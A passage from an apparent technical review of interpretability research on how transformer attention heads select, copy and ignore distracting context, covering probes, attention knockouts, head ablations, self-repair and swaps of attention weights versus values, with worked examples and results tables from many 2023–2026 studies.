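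A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), reports 73% for gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports the gap in a memory task with letters, so it is not limited to looking up pairs.

Errors in other architectures can have a different source. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) probed the fixed-size state of Mamba, a state-space model. The target was easier to decode in the version of the task on which Mamba answered better. The paper therefore attributes the errors to poor storage of the target rather than a failure to extract it later.

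### Whether ignored text stays encoded

If a distractor comes before the question, the causal mask keeps its stored keys and values the same whether or not the question makes it relevant. The mask does not determine whether information about the distractor also reaches the position where the model answers.

Information that supports the right answer often seems to remain encoded when irrelevant content interferes. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found both kinds of content at the same position. Adding an irrelevant prefix left the measured signal at the question's subject effectively unchanged, so a visibly weaker encoding there did not cause the interference. Heads that copied a distractor's word also passed on some of the information associated with it.

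Ignored input can also affect the output. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that if "Bananas are yellow" precedes a question about where Greece is located, Llama-3.1-8B gives "yellow" a higher score as the next word. Even a single random word gets a higher score after it has appeared in the prompt. The right answer's score usually drops only a little. This is closer to Treisman's attenuation than to a filter that blocks ignored input. A more direct test would be to train a probe to identify the distractor and score it only on prompts that the model answers correctly.

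A distractor can also make the target harder to decode without causing an error. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, gave Llama 2 Chat 70B a passage containing one of four invented passwords, then up to five irrelevant passages, and asked for the password. They measured how many bits of information about the password a linear probe could extract at the end of the question, where 2 bits would identify it. One irrelevant passage reduced the extractable information from 1.08 bits to about zero in layers 35 to 39, but only from 1.83 to 1.78 in layers 45 to 49. The model still answered nearly every question correctly.

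Ju and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant text interferes with knowledge the model has already encoded. But that text came after the password, so the causal mask prevented it from changing the vectors at the password's positions. The drop must have arisen at later positions, perhaps because attention heads moved the password information to the end of the question at a later layer. So a failed probe at one layer and position does not show that the model lacks the information.

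### From unused information to failed selection

When a probe decodes the right answer on items the model gets wrong, the model may have encoded the answer but failed to select it. Drawing that conclusion requires excluding several other explanations.

The probe may have found a cue that is only correlated with the answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone helped predict whether a model's program would pass its tests, so the paper removed the linear effect of length from the vectors before probing them. Karim and colleagues' prompts have a similar problem. Each gives values to only two keys, so a probe could do well by detecting which candidate appears besides the distractor, without any information about which key it belongs to.

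Ravulapalli and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the list of pairs fixed and asking about each entity in turn. A probe that only detects which tasks appear in the list, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. Their probes' predictions changed with the entity being asked about, and their accuracy was on average 37 percentage points above that baseline.

This result also makes it less likely that the probe does the computation itself. If the vector at the end of the prompt held the whole list and the question separately, the probe would have to match them. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, which is not enough to look up an entity in a list that changes with every prompt, so the model must have done the matching.

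In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) checked that linear probes do not work out answers by themselves. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given point. They measured the probe's success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance. For paths of four to six moves, which Qwen3-0.6B could not follow, the probe's AUC was only 0.58. A probe that could work out the endpoint by itself would have done much better.

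A harder objection is that later layers may be unable to use information in the format that the probe reads. The information would then be present but not usable, which is closer to an encoding fault than a selection fault. One way to test this is to push the model towards the probe's answer and see if its own answer changes. Whenever the probe and the model gave different answers, Ravulapalli and colleagues added a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's, applying it at the last position. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length corrected far fewer errors.

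So later layers can respond to these directions. But the added vector was half as long as the residual stream vector, and later layers may not respond to the model's own weaker signal. Ravulapalli and Chadha accept that such steering does not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the known right answer corrected only 18% of errors.

The information may also reach the output but not change the model's final choice. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example in which the right answer is A or B, equally often. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when it is wrong, so it always answers A. A probe could identify the right answer on every error, but so could anyone who looked at the score for B. The model has not lost any information, and its attention heads may have selected exactly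 what they should.

Villuri and colleagues found a real case of this. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half were false. A probe separated true from false conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's internals. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the scores shrank to 0.008.

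A probe should therefore have to beat the model's output scores, not just its answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a probe on the final vector with a classifier that read the output scores, using errors made by Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. They detected no advantage for the probe, but the test was weak. The probe was right on 14% of errors and the classifier on 18%, about the same as guessing at random among the six listed tasks. Both had few training examples and were tested on a new wording of the prompt. In another of their experiments on the same model, a probe at a better-chosen layer was right on 95% of errors.

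The position a probe reads from matters as much as its accuracy. When a question follows a list, information about the particular pair it asks for can reach the end of the prompt only if attention heads select it. If a probe finds the answer there, at least some selection has succeeded, and the fault more likely lies in the readout. This applies to most of the errors described above, including those that Karim and colleagues call routing failures. If selection had failed, the answer would be decodable at the target's own position but not at the end of the prompt.

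| Answer decodable at the target | At the end of the prompt | From the output scores | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Encoding |
| Yes | No | No | Selection |
| Yes | Yes | No | Readout |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Final choice |

The "no" entries are less certain than the "yes" entries, because another probe might succeed where this one failed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which vectors taken from a model steered its output in 5 of 72 cases although three decoders, one nonlinear, could not read the answer from them. A diagnosis of failed selection depends on a "no" at the end of the prompt, so it needs support from experiments that change what the heads attend to.

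## Removing and redirecting attention

If a probe can read a fact at the position where it appears but not at the end of the prompt, the attention heads may have failed to select it. To test this, researchers change what the heads can read and see whether the answer changes. They can remove a piece of text, some of the connections to it, or a whole head. Any of these can make a distractor's influence disappear, so they are easy to confuse.

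### Four ways to remove an influence

In the earlier prompt, Anna has the key, Ben has the map and the question is who has the key. The simplest way to test how much the distractor, the statement about Ben, influences the answer is to delete it. Deleting it removes all of its influence, but also moves every later token to a new position, which can affect the answer too.

An attention knockout leaves the text in place and blocks chosen positions from attending to it. The experimenter sets the attention scores for the blocked tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero. If $B$ is the set of blocked tokens and the other scores stay the same, the remaining weights grow to

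$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{r \in B} \alpha_{ir}}$$

If the experimenter blocks every later position from attending to the distractor in every layer, none of the distractor's content can reach the answer. The effect is the same as deleting the text, except that the other tokens keep their positions. A knockout in only some layers does not remove information that earlier layers have already moved to later positions.

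The experimenter can also block only the last position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the tokens about Ben. Other tokens, such as the words of the question, can still pick up information about Ben and pass it to the last position. The vectors at all other positions in the prompt stay exactly the same because none of those positions attends to the last one.

Ablating a head removes what that head carries from every token, including the target. Other heads can still read the distractor.

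| Intervention | Direct influence on the answer position | Influence relayed through other tokens | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | Removed | Removed | Later tokens change position |
| Block all later positions | Removed | Removed | Their attention moves to other tokens |
| Block the answer position | Removed | Kept | Its attention moves to other tokens |
| Ablate a head | Removed for that head | Removed for that head | The head's other work stops too |

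Blocking all later positions from attending to a token removes both its direct influence on the answer and the influence relayed through other tokens. Blocking only the answer position removes just the direct influence, so the difference between the two effects estimates how much influence other tokens relay.

This estimate can be too high if the two routes carry the same information. Suppose either route alone would make the model answer "Ben". Blocking only the answer position then leaves the error in place, while blocking all later positions corrects it. The estimated effect of relaying would equal the whole effect, even though the direct route alone could have caused the error.

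### How distracting images reach the answer

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used knockouts to study models that answer questions about images. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B one relevant image and five distractors, followed by a multiple-choice question. For the 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the relevant image alone but incorrectly with the distractors added, they counted how many it answered correctly under each knockout with the distractors still present.

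| Positions blocked from reading the distractors | First 9 layers | Middle 9 layers | Last 10 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| All text after the images | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% |
| Every position outside the distractors | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% |

In the middle layers, blocking all the text repaired 44 percentage points more than blocking the answer position alone, so most of the repairable interference seems to pass through the question and the other text. Consistent with this, the answer position put over 90% of its attention on text, and a heat map of that position alone would make the distractors look almost irrelevant. Blocking the text in the last layers did little, probably because the information had already moved.

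Even when no position could attend to the distractors in any layer, 24% of the failures remained. The distractors' content cannot have caused these failures, but the relevant image still had a different position, and the markers separating the images were still there. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, this model's accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for real distractors. Extra length and changed positions therefore cause some of the harm.

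They also tested a mask that stops each image from attending to anything before it. Applied in the middle layers, it fixed only 10% of the failures and broke 57% of the answers that had been right despite the distractors. Blocking the text from attending to the distractors broke only 5%. One possible reason for the damage is that the mask also stops the images from attending to the first token, the usual attention sink.

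Huynh and colleagues conclude that selection is not the bottleneck, partly because telling the model which image was relevant recovered an average of only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost. But naming the image recovered about half of the loss on two of the five benchmarks and lowered accuracy on the other three. With a single distractor, the prompt that named the image did worse on average than the ordinary prompt, so its wording may itself have lowered accuracy.

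Their conclusion also depends on using "selection" to mean identifying the right image. By this report's definition, a model also selects the wrong input when its question tokens draw on a distractor image, so the knockouts point to a selection fault at a position before the answer.

### Removing heads

Researchers first removed attention heads on a large scale to make models smaller. In 2019, Michel and colleagues pruned up to half of a model's heads while keeping its accuracy high, according to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026). Voita and colleagues showed in the same year that most heads can be pruned, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026). But a head may still be active even if removing it does not hurt performance. It may do something the test does not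 measure, or other heads may do the same job.

When removing a head does change the model's answer, the result is also hard to interpret. Naufil switched off heads one at a time in the last 12 layers of Aya-23, a multilingual model. For one question, the right answer was "insoluble uranium compounds", and removing any one of eight different heads changed it to "soluble uranium compounds". It is unlikely that all eight specialise in this distinction. The model was probably already so close to changing its answer that many small disturbances could have had the same effect.

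### Self-repair

Removing a head can also change what other heads do. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three *name-mover heads* copy the name to the end of the prompt. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John". Removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The effect of removing the name movers and the backups together is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

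Ablating heads one at a time can therefore miss both groups. In an extreme case, either of two heads is enough to supply the answer. Removing just one has no effect, so each looks irrelevant, but removing both eliminates the answer.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure a head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads $S$:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

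Here $z$ is the intact model's output, the subscripts list the removed heads, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the output. A head with high growth matters more once $S$ is removed. The AUC for ranking known backups above other heads was 0.94 for their method and 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing.

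They also removed the name movers while holding the recovered heads at their original outputs. The margin dropped sharply, which shows that changes in these heads' outputs caused much of the repair.

Some of these are changes in selection. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to names. Without the name movers, the backups attend to names more and copy them. Two other heads normally lower the scores of names they attend to. They attend to names less after the ablation, and this accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Removing heads in one layer can therefore change what later heads select.

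*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also occurs across ordinary training text, even when only one head is removed, though it is imperfect and noisy. A small effect from ablating a head is therefore weak evidence that the head normally does little.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablations

An experimenter who removes a head's output has to replace it with something. *Zero ablation* uses a vector of zeros, *mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and *resample ablation* uses the head's output on another text.

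*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect replacing a head's output with zero to be neutral for the model. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that if the output is never close to zero, a zero can act as a strong and unusual signal. The mean is a better stand-in for missing information, but the head may never produce that value.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert. Suppose a component has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

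$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the component the value it would have for the opposite statement.

For example, suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and the mean over the whole dataset is 5.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
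|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Dataset mean | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampled from a true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Here, zero ablation doubles the signal on both statements instead of removing it, and also reverses its direction on the true one. Mean ablation only halves the signal on the true statement. Two researchers could therefore ablate the same component and disagree about its importance simply because their methods changed the signal by different amounts.

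Ahmad and colleagues also use doses to challenge the usual account of self-repair, in which backups switch on after the damage. They measured how much later components contributed to a model's true-or-false verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component's contribution becomes more helpful as the signal weakens. Such a component is called a *counterweight*. It already opposes the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal only removes that opposition. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after severe damage would stay flat as the signal weakened, then jump.

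Across four models, 68 of 81 components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights.

This is good evidence that some apparent backups are active before any ablation. But the main experiments used a single true-or-false task and removed MLP neurons rather than attention heads. The relationship is also linear only between the normal and the reversed signal. Under either account, the effect of removing a component includes the response of everything after it.

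Different methods sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), zeroing, averaging and swapping activations all ranked GPT-2 small's first MLP as the most important component for recalling facts, although the sizes of the effects differed. The choice of method made a larger practical difference in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where zero ablation required keeping more components in a reduced model to preserve its performance.

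All three methods replace the head's whole output, so they remove its selection and its content together. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a more specific ablation that gives every available token the same weight and leaves the values unchanged. This removes the head's selection between tokens, but the head still passes on their average content. If the head normally adds nothing because it attends to a sink, the ablation can create a new disturbance by making it add the average of all the values.

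### Forcing heads onto the wrong word

Researchers can control what a head attends to instead of removing the head. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In "The woman by the window is", the subject is "woman" and "window" is a distractor. The experiment forced all four heads to attend only to "window" when the model processed "is". If the model relied on these heads to identify the subject, it should have preferred "dusty" to "amused" as the next word.

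They measured this with a subject preference $\sigma$. Let $P$ be the probability of "amused" when the only options are "amused" and "dusty", $P_s$ the same probability after "The woman is", and $P_d$ after "The window is":

$$\sigma = \frac{P - P_d}{P_s - P_d}$$

A value of 1 means that the model treats "woman" as the subject as clearly as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 means the same for "window".

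Across the test sentences, the average preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. For example, if the model gives "amused" a probability of 0.9 after "The woman is" and 0.1 after "The window is", the probability of "amused" would fall from about 0.85 to 0.68, so the model would still clearly prefer it.

Timkey and Linzen also compared these heads with random sets of four others. They moved each set's attention between the subject and the distractor, and repeatedly resampled the heads and sentences. On pairs such as "amused" and "dusty", the random heads had the larger effect in 12.32% of the samples, so the difference did not meet the 5% threshold. The difference did meet the threshold on a measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words, where the random heads had the larger effect in 3.46% of the samples. The evidence that the original heads have a special role is therefore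 mixed.

The experiment leaves the model many other ways to get information about the subject. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the other 140 could still attend from the verb to "woman". The four heads could also have picked up information about the subject from "window", where earlier heads may have copied it. The result shows only that these four heads do not control the model's interpretation by themselves, so attention to the subject may still be important. It also comes from one old model and 48 sentences with a single structure.

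### Adding attention

Dangal and Shakya tried a gentler change across whole models. They wanted to know whether function words, such as "of" and "the", and punctuation help a model by relaying information over short distances. If so, more attention to these tokens might improve its predictions. They added a bias $\delta$ to the score of every such token in every head:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \delta \quad \text{if token } j \text{ is a function word or punctuation}$$

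The largest bias, 2, multiplies a boosted token's weight relative to an unboosted one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. But the boosted tokens also compete with one another, and their measured attention rose by only 16 to 24%.

This brought no consistent benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no reliable change. OPT-1.3B improved by about 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, but became slightly worse at 40 to 90. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though this result comes from only two runs.

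Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. However, they verified the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, not at 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of benefit matters most. They acknowledge that sinks could have absorbed the bias at those longer distances. Their experiment also boosted attention to all function words, whether or not they held useful information, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a model attended more to the right token.

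They also argue that the rate at which attention declines with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Attention declines less steeply in OPT, so the model that keeps more of its attention at a distance also retrieves better here, although they describe this result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Two models are too few to establish causation, but the result is not evidence against a link.

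### Four tests of what a head does

Someone who finds that a head matters for a task may conclude that it selects the computation the task needs. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) set out four tests for such a claim and applied them to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers. The clearest example is five heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract times. The first row of the table covers all five heads, and the other two rows cover only the most important one.

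| Test | What Quirke did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removed the heads and measured the log-probability of the right answer | It fell by 1.875 on this task and by at most 0.486 on the others |
| Repair | Put the head's original output back in the same prompt | This undid 82% of the damage at the prompt's positions and 6% at the answer's |
| Transfer | Moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 |

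The remaining test, decodability, is whether a probe can identify the task from the heads' outputs. For Qwen's selected sets of five heads, probes identified the type of task with 77 to 91% accuracy.

The first three tests suggest that this head may be the one that signals addition. The transfer result alone also suggests this, but a control points to a different explanation. When Quirke took the output from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target prompt, the corresponding rise was 1.338. The transferred output therefore raised many answers at once instead of switching the model from subtraction to addition. This is less surprising because the head is in the first layer, where it has access only to the tokens and their positions. Its output probably carries something about the prompt's wording that later layers need.

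None of the heads or sets of heads that Quirke tested passed the transfer test, but the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. He also checked whether his method could detect a transferable state where one was known to exist. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to a prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. But the same vector could not override an explicit instruction to do something else, which is what the transfer test requires.

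A small model trained on addition and subtraction gave more direct support. In one of three training runs, it formed a compact signal for the operation, and changing this signal switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. Because this signal was in the residual stream rather than in a head's output, Quirke does not rule out a transferable signal for selecting a computation in the larger models. Such a signal could be spread over several heads or stored in the MLPs.

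### Heads that repeat words from the prompt

Models give higher scores to words that appear in the prompt, even irrelevant ones, an effect that *Llama See, Llama Do* calls *contextual entrainment*. A distracting word usually starts with a very low probability, and its appearance in the prompt can raise this by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements have a stronger effect than true ones. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that entrainment can change the opinions a model expresses as well as its factual answers.

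To find the heads responsible, *Llama See, Llama Do* trained a mask that switches heads on and off. Setting the outputs of 3 to 10% of the heads to zero made the models answer much as they would have without the distracting text. The chosen heads seemed to depend largely on the type of fact in the prompt.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) asked whether these were separate mechanisms. They used 19 types of facts, with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but makes "Tokyo" compete with "Beijing". For each type, they searched for the 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the types.

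They measured the preference by the margin $M$, the score for "Beijing" minus the score for "Tokyo". *Recovery* is the share of the lost margin that an ablation restores:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{ablated}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

The 80 heads from the mixed search gave an average recovery of 1.464, slightly more than the 1.404 from heads chosen for the particular type of fact. The two kinds of sets shared about 33 heads on average, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads that the individual searches rarely selected had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.082, and random heads either had no effect or made things worse. Much of the apparent specialisation therefore seems to come from searching separately for heads that work on many types of facts.

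A recovery above 1 means the ablation did more than undo the distractor. Suppose the margin is 5 without the distracting sentence and 1 with it. A recovery of 1.464 would raise the margin to about 6.9, so the ablation must also have favoured the right answer or lowered "Tokyo" in some other way. Zheng and Shi checked for general damage by testing other facts without distractors. Removing the shared heads left performance close to normal, while removing sets of heads chosen for one type of fact did more harm.

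They counted only the prompts, about three-quarters of them, in which the model preferred the right answer without the distractor and the distractor lowered the margin by at least 0.5. The shared heads may therefore be less useful when the earlier text contains something the model needs. Zeroing a head removes both its attention weights and the content it copies, so we cannot tell from these results whether the heads attended too much to "Tokyo" or copied too much from it.

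## Changing attention weights and token content separately

Researchers can change a head's attention weights while keeping its values fixed, or change the values while keeping the weights fixed, to find out whether the head attends too much to a distractor or copies too much from it. This comes closer than any other kind of experiment to measuring selection separately from encoding, but the result depends heavily on which two runs the experimenter compares.

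### Combining the weights of one run with the values of another

Suppose a model gets prompt A wrong and prompt B right. For one head at position $i$, the experimenter records the attention weights and values from both runs. There are two ways to mix them:

$$o(\alpha^A, v^B) = \sum_{j} \alpha^A_{ij}\, W_O v^B_j, \qquad o(\alpha^B, v^A) = \sum_{j} \alpha^B_{ij}\, W_O v^A_j$$

The first output combines A's selection with B's content, and the second combines B's selection with A's content. The experimenter replaces the head's output in run A with one of them, runs the later layers, and measures how far the answer moves towards the right one.

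The two effects usually don't add up to the effect of replacing both. With $\Delta\alpha = \alpha^B - \alpha^A$ and $\Delta v = v^B - v^A$, the full change is

$$o(\alpha^B, v^B) - o(\alpha^A, v^A) = \sum_j \alpha^A_{ij} W_O \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij} W_O v^A_j + \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij} W_O \Delta v_j$$

The last term appears only when both factors change. As an invented example, suppose only the target contributes to the head's output, and its transformed value is a single number. The target has weight 0.2 and value 1 in run A, and weight 0.8 and value 3 in run B. The head's output is 0.2 in run A and 2.4 in run B, a difference of 2.2. Changing only the value adds 0.4, changing only the weight adds 0.6, and the remaining 1.2 is the joint term.

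| Treatment of the joint part | Share due to values | Share due to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 18% | 27% |
| Counted with the values | 73% | 27% |
| Split equally | 45% | 55% |

Researchers differ on how to assign the part of the effect that arises only when attention weights and values change together. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts this joint part with the values. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) averages each effect over both orders of making the changes, which splits the joint part equally. In the latter paper's experiments on learning from worked examples in a prompt, changes in attention drove the improvement.

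The swap also pairs the weight at position $j$ in one run with the value at position $j$ in the other, so the two prompts need to be aligned by position. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, uses prompts that correspond token by token. For a single head, it recomputes the attention scores for the image using the keys from the other run and leaves the values unchanged.

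A swap measures only how much two runs differ in their attention weights or values. If a head has the same attention weights in both runs, swapping them changes nothing, even if the head would be useless with any other weights.

### One case for values and one for weights

The clearest case of an effect carried by values comes from the way models assemble words. A tokeniser may store "poor" as one token, but an experimenter can feed it to the model as "po" and "or", so the model has to assemble the word from its pieces. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured success by comparing the vector at the last piece with the vector for the same word read as one token, both taken near the end of Llama 2 7B. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

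They collected 6,409 such pairs, each with one successful and one failed split that shared a last piece. They then copied the second layer's attention output at that piece from the successful run into the failed one. This moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the word from the successful run, so "err" and "or" came out closer to "poor". The values at the first piece accounted for almost all of this effect. Copying the queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing.

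We would expect this if some heads simply attend to the preceding piece, because that piece is in the same place in both runs. The weights may still be essential, but transferring them between runs changes little. The values are also unusually easy to interpret here, because by the second layer the first piece has passed through only one attention layer, and the only token before it is the start marker. Any difference between its values in the two runs comes from the piece itself.

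In control pairs, which shared the first piece and differed in the last, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings over information about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option. A few attention heads in the middle layers largely determined whether the model switched to the wrong answer. The main one in Llama 3 copies whichever option it attends to. Its value-output product mapped each option's average vector almost exactly onto the corresponding answer signal (cosine similarity above 0.99). By patching only this head's attention pattern, the researchers found that persuasion works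 mainly by redirecting attention.

Both prompts contain the same four options, so changing only where the head attends can produce the right answer. In the word experiment, however, no change to the attention weights could extract "po" from a text that contains only "err" and "or". Whether an effect comes from the weights or the values therefore depends partly on whether both prompts contain the content needed for the right answer.

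At an earlier stage in the persuasion case, heads in shallower layers read keywords in the persuasive passage and write a signal into the options' vectors. The later heads compute their keys from these vectors, so the signal redirects their attention. A change in what the model encoded therefore changed what it selected.

Models can differ in whether they change attention or representations, even on the same task. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied conflicts between an image and general knowledge, such as an object shown in an unusual colour. When the prompt called for general knowledge, Qwen-VL 3B moved attention from the image to the text, while PaliGemma 3B kept its attention on the image and changed the representation.

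### When a retrieved text contradicts the instructions

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the full swap to a practical problem in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*. Language models often receive a *skill*, a written procedure for a type of task, along with texts retrieved by a search, and the two can partly conflict. In one example, the skill requires vegan cooking, but the retrieved tiramisu recipe includes eggs and mascarpone. The model should reject those ingredients and use the rest of the recipe.

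The SourceClash test has 1,271 tasks, each with several versions of the retrieved text. Averaged over nine models, 25.7% of answers were valid when the text contradicted the skill, compared with 78.2% when the text repeated the skill's requirement.

They ran the swap on four open models at an early step in writing the answer, when the effect of the conflict had become large. They replaced the attention weights, the values or both in the conflict run with those from the supportive run, and measured the model's preference for the valid answer over the invalid one as a difference in log-probability. The table shows the effect of replacing only the weights or only the values as a share of the effect of replacing both.

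| Model | Values, full prompt | Weights, full prompt | Values, retrieved text only | Weights, retrieved text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 15.1% | 55.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.7% | 12.2% | 52.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64.8% | 12.1% | 70.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6% | 8.5% | 84.7% | 26.3% |

For the full prompt, the separate shares for the weights and the values leave 9 to 23% of the difference unexplained, which is the joint part. The values would account for more than the weights even if we assigned the entire joint part to the weights. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the difference lies mainly in what tokens pass on rather than in where the model attends.

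However, the comparison favours values from the start because the two prompts contain different text. The supportive passages endorse the valid answer, while the conflicting ones are designed never to include its required wording. Almost any set of weights will therefore pass on some support for the valid answer when the values come from the supportive passage. If the values come from the conflicting passage, no set of weights can extract the right answer from it, although the heads could attend more to the skill.

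With the skill alone and no retrieved text, only 32.7% of answers were valid, 7 percentage points more than with a conflicting text. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B did slightly better with the conflicting text than with none. Most of the gap between the supportive and conflicting conditions therefore comes from the help that supportive text gives. The swap may largely measure the benefit of importing that help, and is weaker evidence about why models fail to ignore a conflicting text.

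The values also reflect earlier attention. The skill comes first in the prompt, so the causal mask keeps its vectors identical in both runs. This guarantees the result that replacing those vectors had almost no effect on the answer. The task and final instruction come after the retrieved text and have the same wording in both runs. Apart from shifts in position, their values can differ only because earlier heads attended to the retrieved text.

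The values outside the retrieved text had the larger effect. Jiang and colleagues looked for directions in the tokens' contributions that distinguish the two conditions, then removed these directions from new conflict runs. Removing directions found in the retrieved text improved the preference for the valid answer by 0.11 to 0.22. Removing those found in the rest of the prompt improved it by 0.63 to 0.95, and removing random directions had almost no effect. They warn against concluding that the conflict has spread to every other position. A difference in values can also begin as a selection error. If a head in layer 5 wrongly copies "eggs" into the final instruction, a swap in layer 20 will show the result as a difference in values.

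A second experiment on these contributions compared texts that recommend certain ingredients with texts that reject the same ingredients. The models represented this difference, and removing the direction for it improved the preference by 0.22 to 0.44. So "content" includes signs of whether to use a piece of information, which can affect later selection.

The intervention also modestly increased the proportion of valid written answers, from 17.4% to 23.3% in Llama-3-8B and from 25.6% to 31.1% in Qwen3-14B. These increases are about a tenth of the gap to the supportive condition.

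### Remembering the letter N places back

Gong compared attention with content in a memory task that psychologists give to people. The model reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter $N$ places back. The difficult cases are *lures*, letters that match at a nearby but wrong distance. With $N = 2$, a lure might match the letter three places back but not the one two places back. Across 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the median rate of wrongly reported matches was 79% for lures that matched right next to the target position and 4% for other non-matches.

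Attention may be too imprecise and land on a neighbour of the target, or it may land on the target and the content of other letters may then corrupt the decision. To distinguish these two explanations, Gong measured where the five most important heads attended when the model made a mistake.

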